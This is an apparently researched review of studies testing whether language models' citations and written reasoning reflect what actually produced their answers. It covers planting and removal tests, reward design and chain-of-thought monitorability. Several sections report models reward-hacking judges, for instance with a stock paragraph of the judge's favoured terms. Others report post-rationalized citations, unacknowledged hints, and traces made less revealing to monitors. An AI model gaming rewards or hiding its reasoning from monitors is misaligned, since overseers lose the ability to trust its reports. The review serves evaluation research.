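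These citation scores probably overstate the improvement, because the program chose drafts using the same entailment model and nearly the same measures that scored the final answers. When Gao and colleagues selected answers by citation recall, the automatic score rose almost twice as much as the human one. Li and Ng had no human ratings. The version without the citation score better indicates the real gain, since it didn't select for the test measure. It still beat the ordinary prompt by about 13 points in recall and 5 in precision.

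Tree search mattered most for correctness, which fell by eight points without it. The model still searched before each sentence when tree search was removed, and this searching accounts for about half of the gain in recall.

The time and tokens needed for an answer depend on how many times the program repeats the four steps. With a limit of 30 repetitions, an answer took 96 seconds and 1,547 generated tokens on average. Ten repetitions took 67 seconds, but the citation scores were no better than those of the best of four ordinary answers. With a limit of 40, an answer took 103 seconds and recall fell from 89.5 to 87.0. Too many rounds of criticizing queries also made the results worse.

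### Training or extra computation?

Li and Ng did not change GPT-4o's weights, so all of Think&Cite's gains come from extra computation when the model answers. This computation is repeated for every question, and other models must also run to score the drafts.

The gains from VERITAS come from training. At answer time, it works the same way as Search-R1, which already wrote reasoning between searches, and neither agent needs a judge.

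CRAFT trains the model to write a reasoning trace and also rewards that trace. Its full traces average 145 tokens, compared with 11 for an answer alone, so the model does more computation for each question. On MuSiQue, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 18.5 points when the model wrote no reasoning, and the full trace with its extra rewards added only 3.2 more. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the corresponding gains were 9.3 and 17.9 points. These results don't separate the effect of writing the trace from the effect of rewarding it, but they show that a comparison with an untrained model can exaggerate the value of reasoning, especially on MuSiQue.

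### Can a model learn to write for the judge?

The main objection to rewarding visible reasoning is that a model may learn what a judge accepts without reasoning any better. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a clear case of this in school arithmetic, using models trained against their own judgements of whether an answer was right, without access to the correct answer. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. Requiring judges from three model families to agree helped only partly, as they still accepted 55% of the errors. The experiment shows how far a judge's score can diverge from actual accuracy, but it doesn't directly test rewards for reasoning traces because Zhou had suppressed the models' reasoning.

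Explanations are open to the same problem. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimizer rewrote a model's prompt to raise a judge's score for the model's explanations. The new prompt made the model begin each explanation with a stock paragraph full of the judge's favoured terms. The paragraph added no meaning, but the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites studies in which models trained on mathematics raised their reward without answering more accurately, by writing many correct but unnecessary steps or hardly any steps.

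CRAFT reports a worrying result for its 0.5-billion-parameter model when it wrote shorter traces without a plan. After training, the model answered none of the questions exactly right, yet the judge found 84% to 92% of these traces consistent, up from at most 14% before training. The model had learned to write traces that passed the checks but didn't lead to correct answers, which is possible because CRAFT awards the judge's point even when the answer is wrong.

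One remedy is to withhold credit for the reasoning unless the answer is correct. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) does this, and scores each sentence of the trace separately. When it detects an unsupported sentence, it also cuts the trace just before that sentence and has the model continue from there. The 0.5B model would have earned nothing for its traces if credit had depended on a correct answer. A model that wrongly called Spelling English would still lose credit for that sentence. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) also penalize unsupported steps, but preserve the valid parts of an incomplete derivation. They report fewer hallucinations with no loss of accuracy.

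Another response is to limit the judge's influence. Xu and colleagues found that performance fell when either of their trace rewards had a weight above 0.05. Applying the information reward from the start of training, instead of delaying it, raised the first check's score from 69.7 to 76.6 but lowered accuracy from 44.7% to 43.3%. They call this reward hacking, but accuracy was still no lower than Search-R1's, so the evidence is weaker than the label suggests. The agent's outputs also became less varied, so accuracy may have fallen because the agent explored too little.

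CRAFT gives a stronger reason to rely less on judges, because most of its gains came from checks run by a program, which confident wording can't affect. But a model can still game those checks by listing the right passages and then not using them, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that gaming persists even when a designer supervises individual steps.

OpenAI is more cautious with its most capable models. It has committed not to train their reasoning traces directly, according to Korbak, Carroll and Baker. The company checks the traces for misbehaviour, and a model rewarded for acceptable reasoning might learn to leave out signs of it. OpenAI later discovered that it had graded some traces by accident. Its report, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, found no clear sign that this made the traces worse at revealing misbehaviour.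 The company could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make misbehaviour harder to detect.

Leaving the trace ungraded doesn't guarantee honest reasoning either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that rewarding only outputs can teach a model to write traces that look misleadingly safe. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study in which training only for correct answers lowered the faithfulness of reasoning by 10 to 14 points without changing accuracy. Rather than avoid step rewards for a citing model, it makes more sense to use them with programmatic checks where possible, withhold them from wrong answers, and test the result with a judge that was not used in training.

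Even with these precautions, a model that remembers Venn's age can earn full marks by post-rationalizing. It can list [1][2] and write out the subtraction without having needed the passages or the arithmetic. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) instead proposes training models so that the information that determines the answer passes from the prompt through the trace. Training for this requires evidence about how the trace affects the answer, which a judge can't get by reading the trace.

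## Testing whether the model used the passage it cites

To test whether a model relied on a passage, a researcher has to change what the model reads and run it again. Wallat and colleagues describe two things that should happen if a citation is faithful. When the researcher alters the relevant information in the cited passage, the model should change its claim or rely on other evidence, such as its memory. When the researcher adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the model should still cite the same passage.

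### Planting the model's words in another passage

The planting test of Wallat and colleagues checks whether irrelevant material can move a citation:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The experimenter takes a short phrase that the model cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and appends it to a passage that the model did not cite for that phrase.
3. The model answers the question again with the doctored passage in its input.
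4. The experimenter checks whether the model now cites the doctored passage for the same phrase.

A stray phrase does not support a claim, so if the citation moves to whichever passage contains the phrase, the model probably chose it by matching words instead of reporting where its answer came from.

Wallat and colleagues ran the test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere built to answer questions from retrieved text. They counted only the new answers that repeated the original phrase, which were 63–70% of the total. In those answers, the model cited the passage containing the phrase 12% of the time when the passage came from an unrelated question, 57% when the model had marked it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

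The abstract reports that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, but this figure comes from tests with one kind of planted passage, not from ordinary use. Cohere's prompt also has the model write an answer without citations before writing the cited version. That order encourages post-rationalization, so a model that cites as it writes might do better.

### Search agents trained to answer correctly

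In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and on three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning. Search-R1 and ReSearch were rewarded for correct answers, and R-Search was also rewarded for steps in its searches. Because all three agents started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's weights, differences between the four models must come from the later training.

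Each model answered about 500 questions from each of four datasets. All the models received the same five passages and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. Khan and Bhuyan then took the longest four-word sequence, by character count, from one sentence of an answer and appended it to another passage. In the model's new answer, they found the sentence that shared the most words with the original sentence and checked which passage it cited.

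In one case, the experimenters asked the base model who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited passage [1], from the article about him. Passage [4] summarized an episode of a Batman cartoon and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. After the experimenters added "Heath Ledger plays the" to passage [4], the model gave the same answer but cited [4], even though [1] was still in its input.

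To measure how much of this the planted words caused, Khan and Bhuyan added a control without them:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

In the main version of the test, the words go into a retrieved passage that the model did not cite. The control rate is zero by design, because removing the words restores the original input, and the model always picks its most probable next word, so it gives its original answer. When the words go into a passage from a different question, the control needs a separate run, because the model might cite the foreign passage even without the words. It did so in 17 of 7,625 cases.

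The control, which omits the planted words, matters most when the words go into a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. When a citation anywhere in the new answer counted, the base model cited the doctored passage 79–90% of the time. Without the planted words the rate was 100%, because the experimenters had selected passages that the answer already cited. Planting therefore lowered the rate by 10 to 21 points, so the 79–90% figure is not evidence of widespread post-rationalization. When Khan and Bhuyan looked only at the sentence that supplied the words, the control rate fell almost to zero and the rate attributable to planting was 11–20%.

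The table gives the attributable rates for the main version.

| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI, questions with a list of answers | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID, questions about Wikipedia | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth, questions about web text | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

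On Natural Questions and HAGRID, about one in seven of the base model's citations followed the planted words. Training for correct answers brought no detectable improvement. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did 3.0 points worse than the base model (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). R-Search also had higher rates on the other three datasets, but those differences could be due to chance. When a citation anywhere in the answer counted, the RAGTruth gap shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant.

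The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points, so it could easily have missed a small improvement. It also kept the agents from searching, although they had been trained to search repeatedly. This may be why Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the base model. An agent that chooses its own evidence might cite it differently.

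The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because, unlike the base model, the agents were trained on search tasks. Separating the two effects would have required a model fine-tuned on the same data without reinforcement learning.

### What a moved citation shows

A model that cites the passage with the planted words may be following the prompt rather than citing unfaithfully. The prompt told the models to answer only from the passages, and after planting, passage [4], a text about the Joker, did contain the words "Heath Ledger plays the". A model could reasonably treat that fragment as evidence. Khan and Bhuyan raise this objection themselves but did not read through the cases to see how often it applies. They also always planted the words at the end of a passage, where a model may pay them more attention.

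Even without this problem, a changed citation doesn't show that the model answered from memory. The model could have learned from passage [1] that Ledger played the Joker and then chosen its citation by a cruder method. An unchanged citation doesn't prove that the model used the passage either, because a model that answers from memory and then carefully looks for the best supporting passage would keep citing [1].

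Evidence from inside a model suggests that answering and citing can be separate. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, ran Llama 3.1 8B twice on short factual questions, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They copied activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and output, from one run into the other. After each change, they measured whether the model was more likely to open a citation bracket or end the sentence.

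One of Van Dort and Heuss's questions is about the capital of Uganda. The word "Uganda" in the question is the same in both runs, but copying its activation from one run to the other was enough to restore or remove the citation. The activation apparently records whether the document mentions the same country. The activation where the model gives its answer was not among those that most affected the citation. They conclude that the decision to cite relies heavily on matching names and can happen in parallel with answering.

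This fits the Ledger case, where a planted name was enough to change a citation. But the main experiments gave the model only one document, so they test whether it cites, not which passage it chooses. The same parts of the network had less effect on HotpotQA, where the model gets several passages. Strengthening those parts raised the share of answers with exactly the right citations only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

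Khan and Bhuyan propose using the planting test in training by penalizing a model whenever its citation follows the planted words. The test takes little compute and needs no judge. However, a model could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore stray phrases at the ends of passages, and could still answer from memory.

### Changing a fact in the passages

Altering the evidence tests more directly where an answer came from. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) look for a value, usually a date, that appears in both the answer and the passages. They replace it with a false one everywhere in the passages, including the titles, and ask the model the question again. The model has used the passages if it gives the false value, and its memory if it repeats the original. They discard answers that give neither value, and most that give both.

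The table shows results for ambiguous factual questions. The last two columns give the share of claims of each kind that carried a citation.

| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

A citation gives almost no indication of whether a claim came from the model's memory. Only 1.2% of claims by Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters came from memory. The rate generally rose with model size, perhaps because larger models remember more.

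The rates also depend on how far the false date is from the true one. The table uses differences of 18 to 40 years. With a difference of 2 to 5 years, the 7B model's rate fell to 4.6%, and with 120 to 200 years it rose to 16.3%. A model may use an ordinary passage but reject one with an absurd date. A model that would have answered from memory may also notice the conflict and answer from the passage instead. The test therefore measures which source the model follows when its memory and the passage disagree, which may not be the source it uses when they agree.

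In about a quarter of its answers, the 14B model gave the false value from the altered passages but also included its memorized value and a note that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as coming from the passages.

The experimenters also tried to identify the memory claims with entailment models, which did no better than chance. This suggests that the models miss changed dates. The original value had been removed from every passage, so no passage could support a memory claim, and a good entailment model should have classified those claims as unsupported. The experimenters attribute the result to post-rationalization, which checks for support can't detect, but that doesn't explain why the models missed claims that had no support.

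Abbas and colleagues' method can't score a claim that requires reasoning, such as Venn's age, because it only tracks values the model repeats from the passages. To test such claims, an experimenter has to work out the new answer separately for each question.

### Removing the cited passage

A removal test, which deletes the cited text, requires no false facts and works for claims that no passage states outright. In SelfCite, Chuang and colleagues use two formulas to check whether a citation is necessary and sufficient. Let r be the claim, C all the text in the model's input, and E the text that the claim cites:

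drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

A large drop indicates a necessary citation, and a hold near or above zero indicates a sufficient one. SelfCite adds the two, and the probability with all the text cancels out:

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

The table applies this to the claim "Venn was 50 or 51", using natural logarithms and invented probabilities. It compares a model that works from the passages with one that has memorized the answer.

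| Model and citation | p, all passages | p, cited passages only | p, cited passages removed | Drop | Hold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads, cites [1][2] | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 3.00 | 0.22 | 3.22 |
| Reads, cites [1] | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 2.08 | −2.30 | −0.22 |
| Reads, cites [1][2][3] | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| Remembers, cites [1][2] | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

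The model that relies on the passages gets the highest reward for citing only the text that contains both years. Even the best citation gets almost no reward when the other model answers from memory, because that model is about as likely to make the claim without the passages.

Chuang and colleagues turned the reward into a training signal in three steps:

1. A model that can already cite individual sentences answers questions about long documents. For each statement, it writes up to ten alternative citations.
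2. A program computes the reward for each alternative and keeps the best one.
3. Preference training teaches the model to favour the answer with the best citations over the same answer with its original citations.

The model scores its own citations, so the method needs no human labels or outside judge. Training on only 2,000 document-question pairs raised average citation F1 on the test benchmark from 73.8 to 77.9 and hardly changed answer correctness. Choosing the best of ten citations without any training gave about the same citation F1 (77.5).

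In training, the best citations tended to be slightly longer than the originals, so a model could learn to cite more text instead of choosing better citations. Chuang and colleagues therefore padded the shorter originals with random nearby sentences. With this padding, F1 on HotpotQA rose from 64.1 to 71.5. Without it, F1 fell to 60.5 and the average citation grew from 84 to 153 tokens. When they increased the training data to 8,000 examples, citations grew to 195 tokens and nearly all of the gain disappeared.

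These scores don't show whether the citations became more faithful, because GPT-4o judged only whether the cited sentences supported each statement, not whether the model had relied on them. SelfCite also compares citations only with others for the same statement. If a model can state Venn's age without the passage, a citation with a reward of 0.10 will still be preferred if the alternatives have lower rewards, and the model will learn to attach it. To discourage this, a designer could require a minimum reward and have the model leave the claim uncited if no citation reaches it.

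Such a threshold would be hard to set, because removal tests are poor at separating claims that came from passages from claims that came from memory. Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods using the labels from their altered passages. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random claim from memory and a random claim from the passages in the right order, where chance is 0.5. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67. The best approach compared the model's predictions with and without the passages at the word in dispute, and averaged 0.79. Even that was too inaccurate for flagging claims from memory, because most claims came from the passages and false alarms would be common.

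A removal test can miss a model's reliance on a passage in two ways. If another passage also gives 1932 as the opening year, deleting passage [1] will barely affect the claim, even if the model took the year from [1]. If the model already knows the answer, it can also produce the claim from memory after the passage is removed. A small drop therefore shows only that the model didn't need the passage, and it may still have used it. A large drop is stronger evidence of reliance, because the claim depended on the passage being in the input.

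### Training a model to report what changed its answer

Researchers can also use removal tests to train a model to state what its answer depended on. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method for this called CREDIT. The model receives a question with a piece of information that points to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage. It writes its reasoning and answer, then a final line naming any information it relied on, or "none".

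To check this line, a program has the model answer the same question four times without the information:

- The information was influential if the model gave the answer it pointed to, but gave that answer at most once in the four runs without it.
- The information was not influential if the model gave a different answer, or gave the same answer in at least three of the four runs.
- If the model gave the same answer in exactly two of the four runs, the program leaves the case out.

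To create training examples, Zhou and colleagues kept the model's reasoning and answer but replaced the final line with the correct one. They then fine-tuned the model on these examples, using about 27,500 for Qwen3-8B. The examples covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, search results from a tool, and answers from another AI.

The table shows results for user suggestions on 105 trivia questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on influential suggestions and the accuracy on the rest, so guessing scores 0.50.

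| Model | Balanced accuracy | Influential suggestions not named | Other suggestions wrongly named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 → 0.85 | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% |

Eleven commercial models without this training scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on a larger set of questions. Claude Opus 5.5 named only 10% of the suggestions that had changed its answer. GPT-5.5 named 55% of them, but also 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

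When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the final lines among the examples, Qwen3-8B stayed at 0.50, so its earlier improvement depended on correct labels and not just on learning the format. They also trained a version to admit the influence in its reasoning instead of its final line. Its reasoning then scored 0.74, but its final line stayed at 0.50. A model that learns to acknowledge a source in its reasoning may therefore still not credit it in the answer, which is the part a user sees.

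A much simpler rule, naming the suggestion whenever the answer matches it, scores 0.76 to 0.89 overall, because models seldom adopt a wrong suggestion unless it has influenced them. In the harder cases, where the answer matches the suggestion but the model might have known it anyway, the rule does no better than chance, while training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77. This gain is better evidence than the overall scores that the model learned something about whether its answer depended on the suggestion, and not just whether the two agreed.

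The improvement carried over to some kinds of information that were not in the training data, as the table shows for Qwen3-8B.

| Information pointing to an answer | In training? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search result from a tool | Yes | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Answer from another AI | Yes | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Answer in a tag before the question | No | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| User who claims to be an expert | No | 0.68 | 0.79 |
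| Note in the system prompt, the developer's instructions | No | 0.62 | 0.63 |

With different wording, the gain for tagged answers shrank to 0.04 and the gain for claimed expertise to 0.08. Variety in the training data also mattered. A version trained only on user suggestions fell from 0.72 to 0.53 on search results because it had learned to credit either the user or no source.

The most relevant test for citation used FaithEval passages that argue for false answers to science questions and are longer and more varied than the training passages. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 in three training runs. Before training, Qwen3-8B credited the passage in 65% of the cases where the passage had made no difference to its answer, and afterwards in 21–38%. When a prompt contained two pieces of information that supported different answers, accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.75, although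 the model still failed to identify many of the pieces that had influenced its answer.

So the gain partly carries over to new kinds of information, but the tests used questions with a single short answer, so they don't show whether a model could do the same for every sentence of a long cited answer. The method also assumes that each piece of information points to an answer by itself. Neither passage [1] nor passage [2] points to Venn's age by itself, so the labels would have to come from removing both.

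The final line also has a narrower meaning than a citation. If a model would have given Venn's age correctly without any passages, the right label is "none", even if it read [1] and [2] and did the subtraction. A reader still needs those two citations to check the age. The line would be most useful beside them, as a warning when an answer depends entirely on what the search happened to return.

Running the model again is still more accurate than asking it whether it used the passage. Zhou and colleagues found that one extra answer generated without the information reproduced their labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, though this figure is somewhat optimistic because that answer was one of the four used to determine each label. The number of extra runs rises quickly with the number of passages. Testing five passages one at a time takes at least five extra runs, and testing every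 pair takes ten more.

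## Testing whether the written reasoning affects the answer

A reasoning trace can be sensible, and even correct, without affecting the answer. Researchers can test whether a trace contributed to the answer by changing it and running the model again.

### Why a trace may have no effect

A citing model still has the passages in its input when it answers, so its answer need not depend on its reasoning trace. If p(y | x, z), the probability of answer y given input x and trace z, is the same for every trace, the trace has no effect on the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model asked for Venn's age answers "50 or 51" with probability 0.90 after a careful trace and 0.89 after a row of dots. The careful trace adds almost nothing, so the model must be computing or recalling the age without relying on what it wrote.

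A model can do only a limited amount of computation in a single step, as Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* For a hard problem, it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. It can subtract 1881 from 1932 without doing this, but a model trained to show its working will write out the subtraction anyway.

### Four tests of a trace

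The standard tests are:

- Stopping early: cut the trace after some of its steps and have the model answer at once. If the answer is already the same before the first step, the model didn't need the trace to reach it.
- Deleting a step: remove one step and have the model answer from the rest. If the answer changes, the step mattered.
- Inserting an error: change one step, cut the trace there, and have the model continue. If the answer follows the error, the trace can control the answer.
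- Changing the input: add a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, check whether the trace mentions the hint.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, point out that stopping or deleting the trace shows whether a model needs it, while inserting an error shows whether the trace constrains what comes next. A model may follow a wrong trace even if it doesn't need one. Jia and Mu cut the trace at the error because a model that receives the complete altered trace and a new message asking for the answer can work the problem out again from the question.

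### A wrong year in the Harlow Bridge trace

Suppose a model has written this trace:

> According to passage [1], the Harlow Bridge opened in 1932. According to passage [2], its designer, Ada Venn, was born in 1881. 1932 minus 1881 is 51.

The experimenter changes 1932 to 1942, deletes everything after the first sentence, and has the model continue. Passage [1] still says 1932. The model could respond in several ways:

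- It subtracts 1881 from 1942 and answers "60 or 61 [1][2]". The written year controlled the answer, and the model didn't correct it from passage [1]. The passages no longer support the claim.
- It writes that passage [1] gives 1932, and answers "50 or 51 [1][2]". The model took account of the trace but checked it against the source.
- It answers "50 or 51 [1][2]" without mentioning the error. The wrong year had no effect on the answer, so the model either went back to the passage or remembered Venn's age.
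- It calculates 61 and then answers "50 or 51 [1][2]". The calculation cannot be the reason for the answer.

If the model ignores the error without mentioning it, it may have reread the passage or remembered the answer. To find out which, the experimenter can put 1942 in passage [1] as well. Only a model that reread the passage will then answer "60 or 61".

The answer "60 or 61" shows only that the trace can override a passage. In the original run the trace and the passage agreed, so either could have supplied the year.

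### Errors carry through more often on hard questions

Jia and Mu inserted errors into the traces of three small models. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, and placed each error a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the trace. The table shows how often the error led to a wrong answer, with the model's ordinary accuracy in brackets. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

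| Model | GSM8K, school arithmetic | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| Qwen 7B, trained by DeepSeek on R1's traces | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

For every model, errors in the reasoning carried through to the answer more often on the question sets it found harder. The Qwen model's figures follow this pattern, although Jia and Mu describe it as an exception. Qwen was much better at recovering from errors than the other models, but the comparison is rough because Jia and Mu selected its traces differently.

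The kind of error could explain part of the pattern, because the errors were changed numbers in GSM8K traces and false statements in the others. Jia and Mu therefore tested both kinds on Gemma. False statements in GSM8K traces carried through to the answer only 6.5% of the time, while changed numbers did so 64.5% of the time in BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic but only 16% to 19% in two other BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Difficulty clearly matters, but the largest contrast comes from a single task in which every number affects the result.

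The table probably overstates the effect on BIG-Bench Hard. Two people who labelled a random sample of Gemma's outputs found that the error carried through in 0% of GSM8K cases, 15% of MMLU cases and 24% of BIG-Bench Hard cases. The automatic labels gave 44% for BIG-Bench Hard. The split between silent recovery and open correction is even less certain, because the share of recoveries counted as silent ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the judge's instructions.

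Errors near the start of the reasoning carried through to the answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for errors near the end. For a citing model, a passage misread in the first line would therefore be more likely to affect the answer than a mistake made just before it.

### What reinforcement learning does to the trace

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, inserted whole arguments instead of single errors. OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for each of 7,186 problems, leading to a particular wrong answer. The researchers put it at the start of the model's trace and let the model continue. They called the reasoning faithful if it met three conditions:

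1. In the original output, the trace and the answer agree.
2. In the new output, they also agree with the inserted argument, or the model says what is wrong before it changes course.
3. The insertion changes the conclusion of the model's own reasoning or its answer.

Across 12 open models, 49.7% of the outputs failed. Most failures broke the second condition. Typically, a model followed the flawed argument for a while and then gave a different answer without explaining why. The pass rate was lowest for code (24%) and mathematics (28%), and highest for legal questions (70%). Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to correct a mathematical error before it can finish, so it has more chances to make the correction without saying so.

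They also compared versions of two models at different stages of training. The table gives the percentage of outputs that met all three conditions.

| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.33 | 65.87 |
| Fine-tuning | 60.05 | 61.38 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.74 | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.32 | 50.93 |

Adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning lowered the score by 10 to 14 points. Han and colleagues think this happened because the reward was based on format and correct answers, not on whether the trace leads to the answer. Rewarding steps may not help. When they applied the step reward from Open-R1, a public reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, inconsistent outputs scored slightly higher on average (0.67) than consistent ones (0.63).

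This definition makes the drop harder to interpret. A model that openly rejects the flawed argument and returns to its original answer fails the third condition, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. If reinforcement learning makes models better at catching errors, it could lower this score while improving their reasoning.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. ("Retrieval" here means recall from the model's memory, not a search for passages.) They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed it toward two different wrong answers at once. Fine-tuning planted one in the model's memory, and a sentence added to the reasoning trace, such as a claim that a reliable expert favours option B, suggested the other.

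A Llama 8B model trained on R1's traces followed the trace 37.8% of the time and the planted memory 38.1% of the time. Further training with reinforcement learning on mathematics and logic questions reduced these figures to 25.9% and 26.2%. Because the model became harder to mislead in both ways, Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model rely more on its own reasoning.

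A model that follows text inserted into its trace less often may have reasoned well enough to reject a bad sentence, or it may have settled its answer without the trace. The rate at which it resists the text doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Jia and Mu would count a lower rate of following the text as evidence that the trace has less control over the answer, so the studies disagree more about what to call the behavior than about what models do.

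Wang, Li and colleagues also measured which option the model would choose after each step of the trace, as in the test of stopping early. In some cases, the planted answer was the most likely choice at first but became less likely as the trace went on, so the reasoning changed the outcome. In others, it remained the most likely choice throughout. Some models also used their traces to justify the planted answer, which the experimenters knew had come from memory. This post-rationalization was more common in models trained on another model's traces and less common in larger models.

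Wang, Li and colleagues alternated reinforcement learning with steps that made the model forget memorized answers, so that the outcome reward would not reward recall. The Llama model then followed the added sentence 19.7% of the time and the planted memory 23.4% of the time. Its accuracy on the training subjects rose to 89.1%, compared with 86.9% for reinforcement learning alone. A similar method might make a citing model rely more on its retrieved passages, but these experiments did not give the model any passages.

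### Whether the trace mentions what changed the answer

A trace can affect an answer and still omit something else that affected it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions and tested 12 open models. Each hint pointed to the same wrong option, in one of six ways. For example, one cited a Stanford professor, and another stated that the model had chosen the option in an earlier conversation. When a model switched to that option, a judge checked whether its trace acknowledged the hint's influence.

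The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters predicted this rate poorly. The kind of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged supposedly stolen answers 79.4% of the time, hints from the professor 53.9%, and their own supposed earlier choice only 35.5%.

These rates depend heavily on the wording of the hints and on the judge. A second way of classifying the same traces gave 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, but 39% in an earlier study with less explicit hints. Young also compared each hinted answer with only one answer given without the hint, so something other than the hint may have caused some of the switches.

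By a count of keywords, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as models suppressing the acknowledgement, but the prompt asked them only to select an option, which gave them little reason to discuss the hint. Whatever the cause, a reader who sees only the answer would miss a note in the trace that a date came from memory.

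### Reasoning without writing it down

The models in these experiments are mostly small or about a year old, and newer ones need written steps less. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied how training affects a model's ability to reason without a written trace and its ability to control what a trace contains. Base models with lower perplexity, which are better at predicting text, reasoned better without a trace. Some architecture changes also improved reasoning without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its trace.

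Wang, Low and colleagues call these abilities imperfect proxies for how much a trace reveals, but expect traces to become less revealing as models improve. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that perplexity and reasoning without a trace are correlated. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested frontier models before release and found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

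If difficulty determines whether a trace affects the answer, as Jia and Mu's results suggest, traces will affect the answers to fewer questions as models improve. A model with 8 billion parameters may need written steps to answer a question that combines two passages, while a frontier model may not need them, even though it could write exactly the same trace.

Designers may be able to train models to write reasoning traces that reveal more about their answers. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a reward based on how much reading a trace reduces uncertainty about the model's own output. The reward needs no labels or judge. It made traces more useful for monitoring in three models whose traces had earlier become less revealing, and more relevant to the final answer in models that hadn't had this problem. However, a model could also earn the reward by stating a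 remembered answer in the first line, so a model that cites sources would still need tests on its retrieved passages.

### How far these results apply to citations

None of these studies tested whether models cite retrieved passages correctly. Jia and Mu used arithmetic, exam questions and reasoning puzzles, while Young and Wang, Li and colleagues used multiple-choice questions. The nearest match is one of RFEval's seven tasks, in which the model reads a paragraph from a biomedical paper and picks the right description of it. The average pass rate on this task was 51.7%, close to the overall figure, but individual models ranged from 14% for GPT-OSS-120B to 82% for an NVIDIA model. Giving a model a text evidently doesn't ensure that its written reasoning determines its answer.

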